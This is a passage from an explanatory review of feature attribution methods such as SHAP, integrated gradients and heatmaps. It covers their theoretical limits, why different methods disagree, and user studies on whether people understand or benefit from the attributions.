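The new scores have limits too, because they don't show the direction or size of a symptom's effect. For the patient with both symptoms, only the two symptoms together guarantee a sickness score of 2, so each gets 0.5. Each would also get 0.5 in the model that adds one point per symptom. The scores correctly mark both symptoms as relevant in both models.

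For complex models, checking whether a prediction is guaranteed for every possible input takes too long, so the researchers' software, nuSHAP, checks only a sample of inputs. If only one patient in the sample has a particular exact blood pressure, that value appears to guarantee the prediction because no other patient in the sample shares it. The researchers also compared nuSHAP's rankings with SHAP's. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, the average similarity ranged from 0.84 for a decision tree on the iris dataset to 0 for a network on handwritten digits, which is more varied than their conclusion that the two are essentially unrelated suggests. Low similarity is also to be expected, since the two methods measure different things.

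### Correlated features and retrained models

An exact attribution describes one trained model, but people often use it to conclude that a feature is important in general. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, show why this fails when features are correlated. They want a ranking of features to have three properties:

- **Faithful:** it matches the order of the scores in the model.
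- **Stable:** it is the same for every model that the training process could produce.
- **Complete:** it puts every pair of features in order. This has nothing to do with scores adding up to the output.

No feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if one possible model relies more on feature j than on feature k and another does the reverse. A complete ranking must put one feature first, and a stable ranking must use the same order for both models, so it is wrong about one model. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies every logical step. They also prove that training will produce both kinds of model if it treats two correlated features symmetrically and depends on a random seed.

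In the earlier example of duplicated features, a model that outputs x1 and one that outputs x2 are equally accurate, but their marginal SHAP scores at (1, 1) are (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5). In a lending model, the two features might be income and debt-to-income ratio, and which one ranks first could depend on the random seed. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

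Their remedy, called DASH, trains many models with different seeds and averages the size of each feature's SHAP values across them. The duplicated features then tie at 0.25 each. They report that with at least 25 models, the order of two features changes less than 1% of the time. However, the ranking no longer orders every pair of features.

The theorem is correct, but it is less damaging to attribution than its name suggests, because faithful attributions should differ when two models rely on different features. Averaging attributions across models is a sensible way to learn which features are useful in the data, but not to explain why one particular model refused a loan. If that model uses only x1, the average wrongly gives half the credit to x2.

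The paper's numerical predictions rest on extra assumptions about training, so the formal proof does not guarantee them either. For models called gradient-boosted trees, the basic formula predicts that when two features have a correlation of 0.9, one will look 5.26 times as important as the other. In simulations, the ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees.

Attributions can differ between types of model even without this kind of symmetry. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) proves that more data does not eliminate this difference if the true relationship in the data contains an interaction. It does not establish how large the difference is for an interaction of a given strength.

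### Why methods disagree

Different methods can also give different attributions for the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used attribution methods. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists mostly compared the top features, their order and their signs, because they did not think the sizes of the scores were comparable.

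Krishna and colleagues then measured the disagreement between six methods. On a network that predicts reoffending from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple predictions. Gradient × input agreed with integrated gradients, and the plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. The two groups disagreed strongly, which makes sense because the first multiplies slopes by the feature's value or its change from the baseline, while the second measures only slopes. The two rankings in the investment example differed in the same way.

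Methods can disagree in this way without any of them being wrong. Before concluding that two methods really disagree, Sarpong and Commey suggest checking that they explain the same output using the same features, use the same baseline and value function, and have small approximation errors. *GRANITE* (2026) addresses two common causes of disagreement, feature interactions and correlated features, by dividing the inputs into regions where these have less influence and the methods agree more.

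Practitioners often seem to lack a principled way to resolve disagreements between explanations. Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked how they resolve such conflicts. In 86% of responses, practitioners either described an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they did not know.

Agreement is not proof of a correct interpretation either, since all complete methods give x the same score in f and g.

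### Do ordinary models escape the theorems?

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues covers a huge class of models, including many that nobody would train. One can reasonably reply that ordinary models are simpler and that attributions may be a good guide to them.

Theory partly supports this. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) defines an explanation as informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that the prediction alone allows. The paper proves that SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, because such a tree can isolate any finite set of other inputs in tiny regions and give them any outputs without changing the SHAP scores. If the depth is at most K, the tree has at most 2ᴷ different outputs, and SHAP becomes informative.

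Limits on complexity therefore help, but this definition is easy to meet. Ruling out one pattern of predictions does not mean a user can tell what will happen when a feature changes. The limit may also be loose, since a tree of depth 20 can have about a million different outputs.

Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images. They tested whether attributions could show the effect of changing a feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did better than guessing on the images.

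The image results are weak evidence against heatmaps, because the test treated each pixel as a separate feature and people usually look at whole regions. The results on tabular data are harder to dismiss, because they came from small networks trained on well-known data.

An ordinary-looking plot of SHAP scores can mislead. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) plotted the scores for age in a model that predicts heart disease, using one patient and the 50 most similar patients. The scores rose with age, but when the researchers increased only the patient's age, the predicted risk fell. Changing the age can also change the scores of other features, such as chest pain during exercise, and the age plot does not show those changes.

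This cannot happen in an additive model, where the output is a sum of separate functions of single features, because the plot then follows the prediction exactly. Günther and colleagues therefore propose a check for whether a model is close enough to additive near a given patient. It varies the age of every patient in the group and records the largest and smallest changes in the prediction. If these are close together, the plot is a good local guide. They were close together in one of the paper's examples and far apart in the misleading one. The check is useful, but it requires querying the model, so the user could look at the resulting predictions directly.

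The defence therefore holds for models that are nearly additive in the range that matters, but users cannot assume that theirs is. The defence is stronger when the question is not about small changes. For example, the researchers who found an enzyme artefact in ChromBPNet wanted to know which DNA patterns accounted for the predictions, and the attributions helped identify them.

### What interaction scores add

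Interaction scores give credit to groups of features as well as to single features. For the patient with both symptoms, they are:

| Part | Score |
|---|---|
| Fever | 5 |
| Cough | 5 |
| Fever and cough together | −8 |

The scores in the table still add up to 2, but now they also give the right total when a symptom is removed. Removing the fever takes away its 5 and the −8, which leaves 5. For the model that adds one point per symptom, the scores would be 1, 1 and 0, so the two models now have different scores.

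For some models, we mainly want to know how the inputs interact. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) gives the example of SigLIP-2, which measures how well a picture matches a text. Scores for single words and single patches of the picture do not show which word matches which patch.

Scoring groups of features as well as single features gives people much more to read. Twenty features form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. According to *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (2025), the most faithful version has a score for every subset, which would be about a million scores for 20 features. One can leave out the larger groups, and *HyperSHAP* (2025) found that groups of up to three captured most of the explanatory power. But that study explained the effects of training settings, not a network's input features, so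 the same may not be true of words or pixels.

Leaving out the larger groups also brings back the problem of how to divide the credit. Suppose the output is 1 when three features are all present and 0 otherwise, and the user wants scores only for single features and pairs. The three-way effect then has to go somewhere, and the definitions that *InstaSHAP* describes put it in different places:

| Definition | Each single feature | Each pair | Total |
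|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2.5 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| n-Shapley values | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |

The first definition does not satisfy completeness. The third does, but it gives every feature a negative individual score even though adding a feature never lowers the output. A reader can't interpret these scores without knowing which definition the software uses.

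Interaction scores also do not distinguish f(x) = x from g(x) = 3x − 2x². Each function has only one feature, so there are no interactions, and x still gets a score of 1 in both.

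## How people read attributions

Even an exact attribution leaves out some of what a model does, and more can be lost before a reader reaches a conclusion about the model. Someone has to choose which parts of the input to score and how to display the scores. The reader then has to notice what is important in the display and draw a conclusion from it.

### What a heatmap does not name

A heatmap shows where the evidence is, but not what the network found there. If the bright area covers a dog's head, the network may have responded to the shape of the ears, the texture of the fur or the colour of the nose. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, describe a heatmap that correctly highlights a breast lesion in an X-ray. The radiologist had already found the lesion, and the heatmap does not help them diagnose it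 or decide what to do next.

*MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) traces this problem to the units that attribution methods score. A single pixel means little, and a square patch can cut an object in half. The method instead splits a picture into connected bright and dark shapes, some nested inside others, and uses Kernel SHAP to score each shape as one feature. It then labels each shape with one of eight sizes and one of six types, such as "circle" or "elongated". A reader might learn, for example, that a large elongated shape added 0.41 to the output.

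Larger units are easier to read, but they can make the attribution less faithful. In a test on 200 pictures, using four size levels instead of eight worsened both the insertion score, which fell from 0.875 to 0.737, and the deletion score, which rose from 0.244 to 0.455. The labels can also be wrong. On 500 photographs of traffic signs, whose true shapes are known, the method found and correctly named the shape 74% of the time. Even a correct label may not help much, as with satellite pictures of industrial zones, where the most important shapes were mostly of the type "complex". Prabhakaran and colleagues expect the method to do worse when a network relies on fine texture, which has no outline to name.

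In a test of MorphoSHAP, 43 people saw pictures with everything masked except the highest-scored area. For each picture, they chose the object from four options or answered "not sure". They were right 89.7% of the time with MorphoSHAP and 91.7% with Grad-CAM. When they then saw the whole picture with its correct label and four heatmaps, they preferred MorphoSHAP's in 60.1% of trials and Grad-CAM's in 15.2%. The paper also reports that people decided fastest with MorphoSHAP, but the differences in time were not statistically significant.

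The paper calls the masking task forward simulation, a test in which people predict a model's output, but the participants named the object rather than predicting the network's label for it. A method that always revealed the object's most recognisable part would do well even if the network ignored that part. The study therefore measures plausibility. It also shows that people can prefer one kind of heatmap while doing slightly better with another.

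### Choosing features that people understand

In a table, the units are the columns, and a developer can leave out the obscure ones before training the model. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues asked people to rate how well they understood each column in two datasets (*Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, 2026). One dataset is used to predict whether customers will leave a telephone company, and the other to predict whether a patient smokes. For each dataset, the researchers trained one model on the five most informative columns and another on the five most understandable columns from a slightly longer list of informative ones. For the smoking data, the second model used age and weight instead of two blood measurements, GTP and serum creatinine.

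The two models differed by less than 0.2 percentage points in balanced accuracy on both datasets. Restricting the model to five columns seems to have lowered accuracy by more than that. The smoking model averaged 83% with all 24 columns, compared with about 75% for both five-column models.

Participants who compared two written explanations of the same case chose the one with understandable columns an estimated 64.5% of the time for the telephone data and 71.5% for the smoking data. Participants who rated explanations separately, on a scale from 10 to 50, gave those with understandable columns only 1.03 points more for the telephone data and 0.08 more for the smoking data, and neither difference was significant. Nobody tested whether the participants understood the model.

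This approach does not make the attribution less faithful, because the model does use the simpler columns. But the model is different from the one the developer would otherwise have built, so the approach cannot help with a model already in use.

### What data scientists noticed

The choice of plot also affects how easy scores are to read. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) describes two common ways of drawing SHAP scores. A waterfall plot gives each feature its own bar, while a force plot joins the same scores into a single bar with red and blue sections. A data scientist who tried to compare features in a force plot asked, "Am I supposed to have some sort of calipers?"

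That data scientist took part in a study by Kaur, Nori and colleagues, *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020). The researchers first interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work. They then built these problems into a task in which a model used 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Eleven other data scientists explored the data and a model. Five used SHAP plots of a model made of decision trees, and six used plots of an additive model.

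The researchers asked about each problem and gave credit for any sign of confusion, suspicion or a wish to test further:

| Problem | Data scientists who noticed it |
|---|---|
| The age of 10% of the high earners had been replaced with the average, 38 | 4 of 11 |
| One type of employer appeared under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Two columns both recorded education | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours were grouped into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |
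| The data might be too old for use today | 10 of 11 |
| Twenty wrong predictions were too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |

On average, the participants noticed about 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7. The false ages made the model's predictions spike at 38, and the plots showed the spike correctly. One participant who used the additive model said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." A SHAP user checked the averages in the data, found that they matched the plot, and concluded that nothing was wrong. They matched because the model had learned the error in the data.

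Kaur and colleagues then used the same models to survey 197 people with machine learning experience, all of whom had access to a tutorial. For plots of single predictions, only 5.6% accurately described what the score axis measured. Another 16.4% gave a partly accurate description, 23.4% repeated the axis title, and 54.6% did not understand the axis. Many thought the scores were the model's predictions or the correct answers in the data.

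Someone who fails to define an axis in a text box may still be able to use the plot. There is stronger evidence of misunderstanding from the roughly half of participants who saw plots with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. They had less confidence in the model than those who saw the real plots, but they did not find the explanations less reasonable and were just as willing to deploy the model. One of them read the rearranged SHAP plots as showing that education, marriage and race pointed to a high income, "which makes actual sense".

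People can make the same mistake with a heatmap. If it highlights the dog and not the grass, the network seems to recognise dogs the way people do. This is evidence that the heatmap is plausible, and readers have little reason to investigate a heatmap that looks familiar.

More experienced participants read the plots more accurately and were less willing to use the model. Users of the additive model also read their plots more accurately than SHAP users did, although the two groups saw different models. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* likewise found that people with better comprehension tended to have less trust when they viewed explanations of biased models. However, everyone in Kaur and colleagues' study saw plots, so the results cannot show whether people would have noticed more problems without plots.

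### From a score to advice

A reader who understands the axis can still draw the wrong conclusion. In interviews for *Explanation Navigator* (2026), participants often read the ranking of features correctly, but four of them also took the sign and size of a score to show which way to change the feature. If a loan applicant's income has a score of −0.3, someone reading it this way might conclude that a higher income would help. The output could instead fall as income rises, as it did for the earlier function that peaked before the input.

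*Explanation Navigator* calls such explanations "leaky" because they leave out information that people need, and people fill the gap with their own assumptions. Switching to counterfactuals, which give a small change to the input that would change the prediction, did not solve this. Four participants who saw a counterfactual inferred that a feature that had to increase must have had a negative effect before.

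Günther and colleagues list several mistakes that a doctor could make with a single SHAP score. Suppose age has a score of −0.22 for a 43-year-old patient in a model of heart disease:

| Conclusion | Why it does not follow |
|---|---|
| Similar patients have a similar score for age | Scores can vary widely even among patients who are nearly alike |
| If a 53-year-old's score is 0, this patient's predicted risk will be higher at 53 | The two patients differ in other ways |
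| Being 43 protects the patient's heart | The score describes the model, not the causes of heart disease |

### How people turn scores into predictions

Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, studied the reasoning itself. They asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting a model's answers, such as whether it would rate a wine as high or low quality. Each case had five features. Some students saw signed scores, which showed how far each feature pushed towards either answer. Others saw only the scores that supported the model's answer, with the opposing ones set to zero, and others saw no scores. The researchers identified four strategies:

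| Strategy | What the person does |
|---|---|
| Sensitive features | Learns which few features usually matter, and ignores the scores |
| Salient features | Looks at the features with the largest scores in this case, and recalls cases with similar values |
| Attribution sum | Adds up the evidence for each answer |
| Importance patterns | Looks for patterns in the scores and ignores the features' values, for example "if acidity matters more than alcohol, the answer is 1" |

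They then tested 335 people online, after excluding another 165 who failed questions about the display. The participants practised on ten cases with feedback, then predicted the model's answers to new cases with and without scores. The table shows how often they were right:

| Scores in practice | Scores in the test | Income | Forest type | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | Signed | 85.8% | 94.7% | 83.8% |
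| Supporting only | Supporting only | 80.1% | 61.7% | 65.4% |
| Signed | None | 79.7% | 56.6% | 66.7% |
| Supporting only | None | 73.7% | 58.6% | 69.1% |
| None | None | 68.4% | 58.0% | 61.3% |

Signed scores helped a lot while people could see them, but this is weak evidence that people understood the model. If the scores are complete, a reader can add up the bars to get the answer without knowing anything about forests. People did best on the forest task, which used SHAP. The other two tasks used LIME, whose scores are not guaranteed to be complete. Once the scores were gone, people who had practised with signed scores did no better on the forest task than people who had never seen them.

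Bin Rawshan and colleagues conclude that practising with scores led to lasting learning. But when participants took the test without scores, only one of the six comparisons with the group that never saw scores was statistically significant.

To find out which strategies the online participants used, the researchers built a computer model of each strategy. The models store earlier cases and choose an answer by a vote among them, with recent and similar cases counting more. The attribution-sum model adds up the scores instead, and if the scores have no signs, it estimates each sign from the stored cases. The researchers fitted the models to each participant's answers and chose the strategy whose model fitted best.

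When people saw both positive and negative scores, everyone whose answers were not best described as random guessing matched the attribution-sum strategy. When they saw only supporting scores, 37% to 39% matched it, depending on the dataset, and 22% to 35% appeared to ignore the scores. Leaving out negative scores simplifies a display but seems to push people towards worse strategies. Many heatmaps also leave out negative scores, and Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest that this may make the heatmaps harder to interpret.

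CoAX reproduced the overall pattern of results well. The accuracy of simulated participants correlated with that of real people at 0.988 across types of explanation, and at 0.952 across strategies on the income data. However, the simulations used strategies and settings fitted to the same people, so some of this agreement comes from the fitting. Despite the high correlations, the simulated participants were 3 to 8 percentage points less accurate than the real ones in every condition on the income data.

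CoAX fit individual answers less well. With signed scores, it typically gave a person's actual answer a probability of about 73%, compared with 65% for a small neural network and 50% for a coin toss. The neural network did better on a measure that penalises models for having more adjustable settings, scoring 21.3 against CoAX's 25.7 (lower is better). CoAX is therefore useful for describing how people reason, but has not been shown to be the best predictor of their answers.

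### Explaining the scores in words

A written summary could warn readers about these mistakes. *ContextualSHAP* (Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo, 2025) sends SHAP scores and plots to a GPT model, along with descriptions of the features and the purpose of the prediction. The GPT model then writes an explanation for either a general reader or an expert.

They tried it on a model that predicts liver disease from blood tests, with five laypeople and two doctors. On a scale from 1 to 5, the laypeople rated their understanding of the explanations at 1.55 with plots alone, 2.64 with a generic summary and 3.28 with the tailored one. The doctors' ratings rose less, from 3.25 to 3.9 and 4.2. The study had seven participants and didn't test what they had understood, so it shows only that the laypeople felt they understood the explanations better.

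The language model can also introduce errors that were not in the scores. In early trials, it sometimes confused the predictive model's average output with its output for the patient, which are the two numbers at either end of a waterfall plot. Dwiyanti and colleagues added instructions that define both.

A subtler problem is that the summary can add medical reasons that SHAP scores don't contain. Their published example explains a patient's high score for the enzyme GGT by mentioning liver or bile duct problems, "possibly due to alcohol use". This is medically reasonable, but alcohol use was not in the data. If the model had learned an error like the spike at age 38, a language model might supply a convincing reason for that too. A safer summary would separate what the scores show from what the language model adds.

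### What practitioners and researchers check

Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, and 70.6% had used feature attribution. Respondents named 16 attribution techniques. They most often chose a method because it was easy to use or well documented (52.9%) or because it was popular (47.1%), while 29.4% cited rigorous research behind it.

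44.1% of respondents said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and the same share had trouble explaining the results to end users. The most common check, also at 44.1%, was to compare the explanation with expert knowledge, which tests plausibility. Only 11.8% had run a user study, and 23.5% had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it.

Even so, 44.1% said the methods had helped significantly and another 32.4% said moderately. Moshkovitz and colleagues caution that satisfied users may have been more likely to respond, and that Kaur and colleagues found enthusiasm among people who misread the plots. The sample was also small, with 34 people, so each person counts for about three percentage points. Some of the benefit may still be real, since a developer can use a rough clue to find a fault and then confirm it in another way.

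Few machine learning papers on explaining models include a user study. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 such papers from three large machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. According to its answers, 77% proposed a new method and 56% claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11% included a user study. When the researchers checked 25 of the answers by hand, they agreed with 88%. The survey left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common, and only 18% of the papers were about attribution or heatmaps.

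Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that researchers should put less effort into new methods and more into defining what an explanation is for and testing whether it serves that purpose. They consider three objections:

- **Existing methods may be too flawed to build on**, so it could be better to abandon them and try new ones. They reply that they want clear goals and tests for future methods, not more theorems about current ones.
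- **New methods can help practitioners now**, while foundations may take years. They accept that quick progress is valuable but think that neglecting foundations wastes effort in the long run.
- **Theory often follows practice**, as it did in deep learning. They reply that deep learning had a clear measure of progress, because predictions kept getting more accurate, and that research on explanations has no equivalent.

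The last reply is the most convincing, because deletion scores can improve for years without anyone learning whether readers understand more. The reply about practical help is weaker, since most of the people they surveyed found the methods useful. They propose keeping automatic measures but checking, for each task, whether better scores predict better human performance.

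## Whether more faithful attributions improve human understanding

Researchers have used three main measures of whether attributions help people: how well the attributions agree with people's intuition, whether people can predict the model's output, and how accurate a person and a model are together. The same heatmap can do well on one measure and badly on another. Suppose a network labels every animal photographed in snow a wolf. When it labels a husky a wolf, a faithful heatmap highlights the snow.

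Most people would explain the picture by pointing to the animal, so the heatmap agrees poorly with their intuition. In forward simulation, people predict the network's output for other photographs, and the heatmap helps if it teaches them to predict "wolf" whenever a photograph shows snow. Team accuracy is how often people give the right answer with the model's help. The heatmap improves it if people reject "wolf" and answer "husky".

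Forward simulation comes closest to what Weld and Bansal mean by intelligibility. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) also describes counterfactual simulation, in which people see an input with its output and explanation, then predict the output after the input changes. This would directly test for the problem with the sickness score, where correct scores wrongly suggest that curing one symptom would help.

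### Agreement with intuition

In their user study for SHAP, Lundberg and Lee asked 30 people to divide the credit for a sickness score between fever and cough. They also told 52 people a story about three men who earned money based on the most questions any one of them answered correctly. The men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, so the group earned $5, and participants divided it among the three men.

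The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. Either of the first two men could have earned the first $4 alone, so they share it equally, and the first man gets the last dollar. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero would give him all $5, because his score is the highest at every point on the line. People's answers in both stories were closest to SHAP's.

The participants already knew the rule that produced each output and had no network to understand, so the study tests only whether a way of sharing credit is plausible. Lundberg and Lee explicitly assume that a good explanation should match the one given by people who understand the model. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection that such people don't need the explanation applies here. A story about dividing money also leads people to think about fairness. If they had been asked whose score determined the earnings, more people might have given the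 first man everything.

*Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2026) also measures agreement, but with ratings and on a much larger scale. In this study, 24 people rated explanations that 20 methods, including SHAP, produced for 1,000 pictures. They answered six questions, such as whether the explanation matched how they would explain the label themselves, whether they could trust it and whether it was easy to understand. Their roughly 633,000 ratings form the PASTA dataset. The researchers also trained a small network to predict how people would rate new explanations, so that developers could estimate ratings without running a user study.

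The predictions are fairly rough. The best version had a rank correlation of 0.50 with the most common rating of whether an explanation matched the rater's own, compared with 0.84 for a single rater. For ratings of whether an explanation was easy to understand, the correlations were 0.25 and 0.72.

Even perfectly predicted ratings would only measure how much people like an explanation. Kazmierczak and colleagues adjusted RISE to favour heatmaps with high predicted ratings. RISE makes heatmaps by running a network on randomly masked copies of a picture. For a picture labelled "home or hotel", optimising for the rating alone raised the predicted rating from 4.13 to 4.32 but cut a measure of faithfulness from 0.098 to 0.033. The heatmap began to highlight areas that had not mattered before and to leave out others that had. For a second picture, faithfulness hardly changed.

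Ratings and faithfulness don't always conflict. Choosing the explanation with the highest predicted rating for each picture gave an average faithfulness of 0.063, compared with 0.058 for all the methods together. But a high rating does not show that the network used the highlighted area, or that the rater could predict what the network would do next.

### Person and model together

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) measured how accurate people were when working with a network. They showed 320 people pictures, each with the network's label and confidence, and asked whether the label was right. Some people also saw a heatmap, and others saw three similar training images with the same label. The network had classified a third of the pictures correctly and made ordinary mistakes on another third,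 and the researchers had altered the rest slightly to fool it.

The table shows how often people judged the label correctly. Extremal perturbation searches for the small set of pixels that best preserves the network's confidence.

| Shown besides the label and confidence | Everyday categories | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
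| Heatmap of eye-catching objects, made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On everyday categories, the heatmaps made little difference, and a heatmap unrelated to the classifier did about as well as the real ones. Showing people similar training images worked better than Grad-CAM. On dog breeds, extremal perturbation and the training images both made people significantly less accurate than they were with no explanation. Few participants knew the breeds well, so a heatmap over the dog's body didn't help them judge the label, and explanations tended to make them accept wrong labels.

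The results also depend on how often the network is wrong. Nguyen and colleagues reweighted the unaltered pictures to match how often each kind occurs in the full datasets. On everyday categories, accuracy was then 80.8% for the network alone, 84.8% for people who saw only its confidence, and 88.8% for the best group with heatmaps. On dog breeds, the network alone scored 81.1%. People with heatmaps did worse than that, but people with similar training images reached 82.9%. So heatmaps can help a team in ordinary conditions, even if they add almost nothing when most of the labels are wrong.

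The study also compared team accuracy with three automatic scores, and no correlation was above 0.22. All three scores measure how well a heatmap overlaps with a box that a person drew around the object, which is a measure of plausibility. The low correlations therefore don't show that faithfulness fails to help people, though other researchers sometimes cite them as evidence of this. The study also provides no direct evidence about integrated gradients or SHAP, because Nguyen and colleagues dropped both after a pilot in which their heatmaps were too noisy to be useful.

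### A placebo explanation

People might do better with any explanation simply because it makes them pay more attention. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) controlled for this with a placebo, a bar chart of random scores that looked like a real explanation. In the study, 796 people compared two models that predicted the price of Airbnb listings in New York and chose the one they thought was more accurate. One model had learned from New York listings and the other from Los Angeles listings, so the first was more accurate.

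Some participants saw SHAP scores. Others saw the weights of a linear model, either a Lasso or ridge regression, which keeps all the features. The table shows how often people chose the better model:

| Explanation | 19 numeric features | Eight more features, mostly categories |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge weights | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso weights | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

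The random scores contained no information, but people in the second column still chose correctly 60.2% of the time. Dinu and colleagues suggest they may have picked whichever model had the smaller displayed error on the example, which was the right choice in six of the ten examples. Without the placebo, SHAP's whole lead over guessing would have looked like a benefit of the explanation. Compared with the placebo, SHAP's benefit is about 9 percentage points on the larger set of features and 3 on the smaller one.

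The ridge weights shown to people came directly from the model, so they were as faithful as weights can be, yet people did worse with them than with random bars on the larger set of features. One reason may be that people saw only the top features, and a large weight does not always mean a large effect. The task is also unusual, because people can judge which of two models is better without predicting what either will do.

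### Learning to predict the network

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) used forward simulation with 1,150 people, about 720 of whom remained after screening. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the network's answers and, in most groups, a heatmap for each, then predicted the answers for seven new pictures without heatmaps. Because the heatmaps were hidden during the test, participants could not get the answer directly from the explanation, whereas people in the forest task described earlier could do so by adding up SHAP scores.

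In the first of three tasks, the network told wolves from huskies by the background. In the second, it sorted leaves into two plant families that laypeople find hard to distinguish. In the third, it often confused two species of fox. The table shows participants' accuracy divided by that of people who had trained without heatmaps, so a score above 1 means the heatmaps helped. An asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement. Occlusion covers parts of a picture in turn and records how the output changes.

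| Heatmap during training | Wolf or husky | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made without the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Absolute gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Heatmaps clearly helped in the first two tasks. By the third session, people who had seen Grad-CAM heatmaps predicted the wolf-or-husky network's output correctly 84% of the time, compared with 63% for those who had seen none. The heatmaps made without the network did not help, so extra attention alone does not explain the benefit. But no method helped with the foxes, and the best method differed between the other two tasks.

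Colin and colleagues then compared usefulness with each method's deletion score. They found no clear relationship, or perhaps a weak negative one, and some of the least useful methods had among the best deletion scores. This is good evidence that deletion scores poorly predict which heatmaps will help people, but weaker evidence about faithfulness itself, because deletion tests have problems and the comparison covers only six methods on three tasks. The heatmaps also differed in complexity, and simpler ones were more useful in the wolf-or-husky task.

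Colin and colleagues think heatmaps didn't help people with the fox task because they show where the evidence is but not what it is. Heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike, which supports this explanation. But the researchers proposed it after seeing the results, and the fox task was the only one where heatmaps didn't help, so the explanation needs further testing.

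### Heatmaps with a known degree of correctness

To test whether faithfulness itself matters, an experiment has to vary only how faithful the heatmaps are. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with 200 people in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*. They review three earlier experiments that compared correct explanations with deliberately wrong ones, including one in which wrong explanations made people worse at classifying birds. But those experiments tested only the two extremes and measured team accuracy, and people could partly rely on their own eyes.

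Baer and colleagues instead used abstract line graphs, which nobody had prior knowledge about. Each graph was a random, wandering line of 200 points. They added a 30-point-wide peak for class A or valley for class B somewhere along it. The line also had its own peaks and valleys, so the added one was hard to find without help.

A fully correct heatmap highlighted the added peak or valley. To make a less correct one, the researchers slid the highlight left or right until it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of the correct region. The colours, noise and smoothness stayed the same. Each person saw only one level of correctness. They practised on 20 graphs, learning after each one which class "the AI" had chosen. They then predicted its choice for 20 new graphs with heatmaps but no feedback.

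Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. After the test, participants also described the pattern that they thought the AI used:

| Correctness of the heatmaps | People | Mean prediction accuracy | Named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Participants were clearly less accurate with heatmaps that were 70% or 55% correct than with fully correct ones, so a large loss of correctness does harm understanding in this task. The main effect was that fewer people worked out the rule. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 80% of the graphs correctly, while many others stayed close to chance. At 70% and 55% correctness, nobody scored above 75%.

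Accuracy may have fallen so far because of how the highlight moved. A highlight shifted to the left covers the rising side of a peak or the falling side of a valley, while one shifted to the right covers the falling side of a peak or the rising side of a valley. Someone who looks only at whether the highlighted line goes up or down therefore learns nothing about the class. Some participants did say that the AI used trends.

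Accuracy was 6.6 percentage points lower at 85% correctness than at 100%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a drop of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Before the experiment, Baer and colleagues had chosen 10 points, or two extra errors in 20 graphs, as the smallest drop that would matter. The interval includes both no drop and drops of more than 10 points, so the data can't show whether the loss of correctness did harm. For the step from 70% to 55%, the interval ran from a drop of 7.0 points to a gain of 3.2, which rules out a drop of 10.

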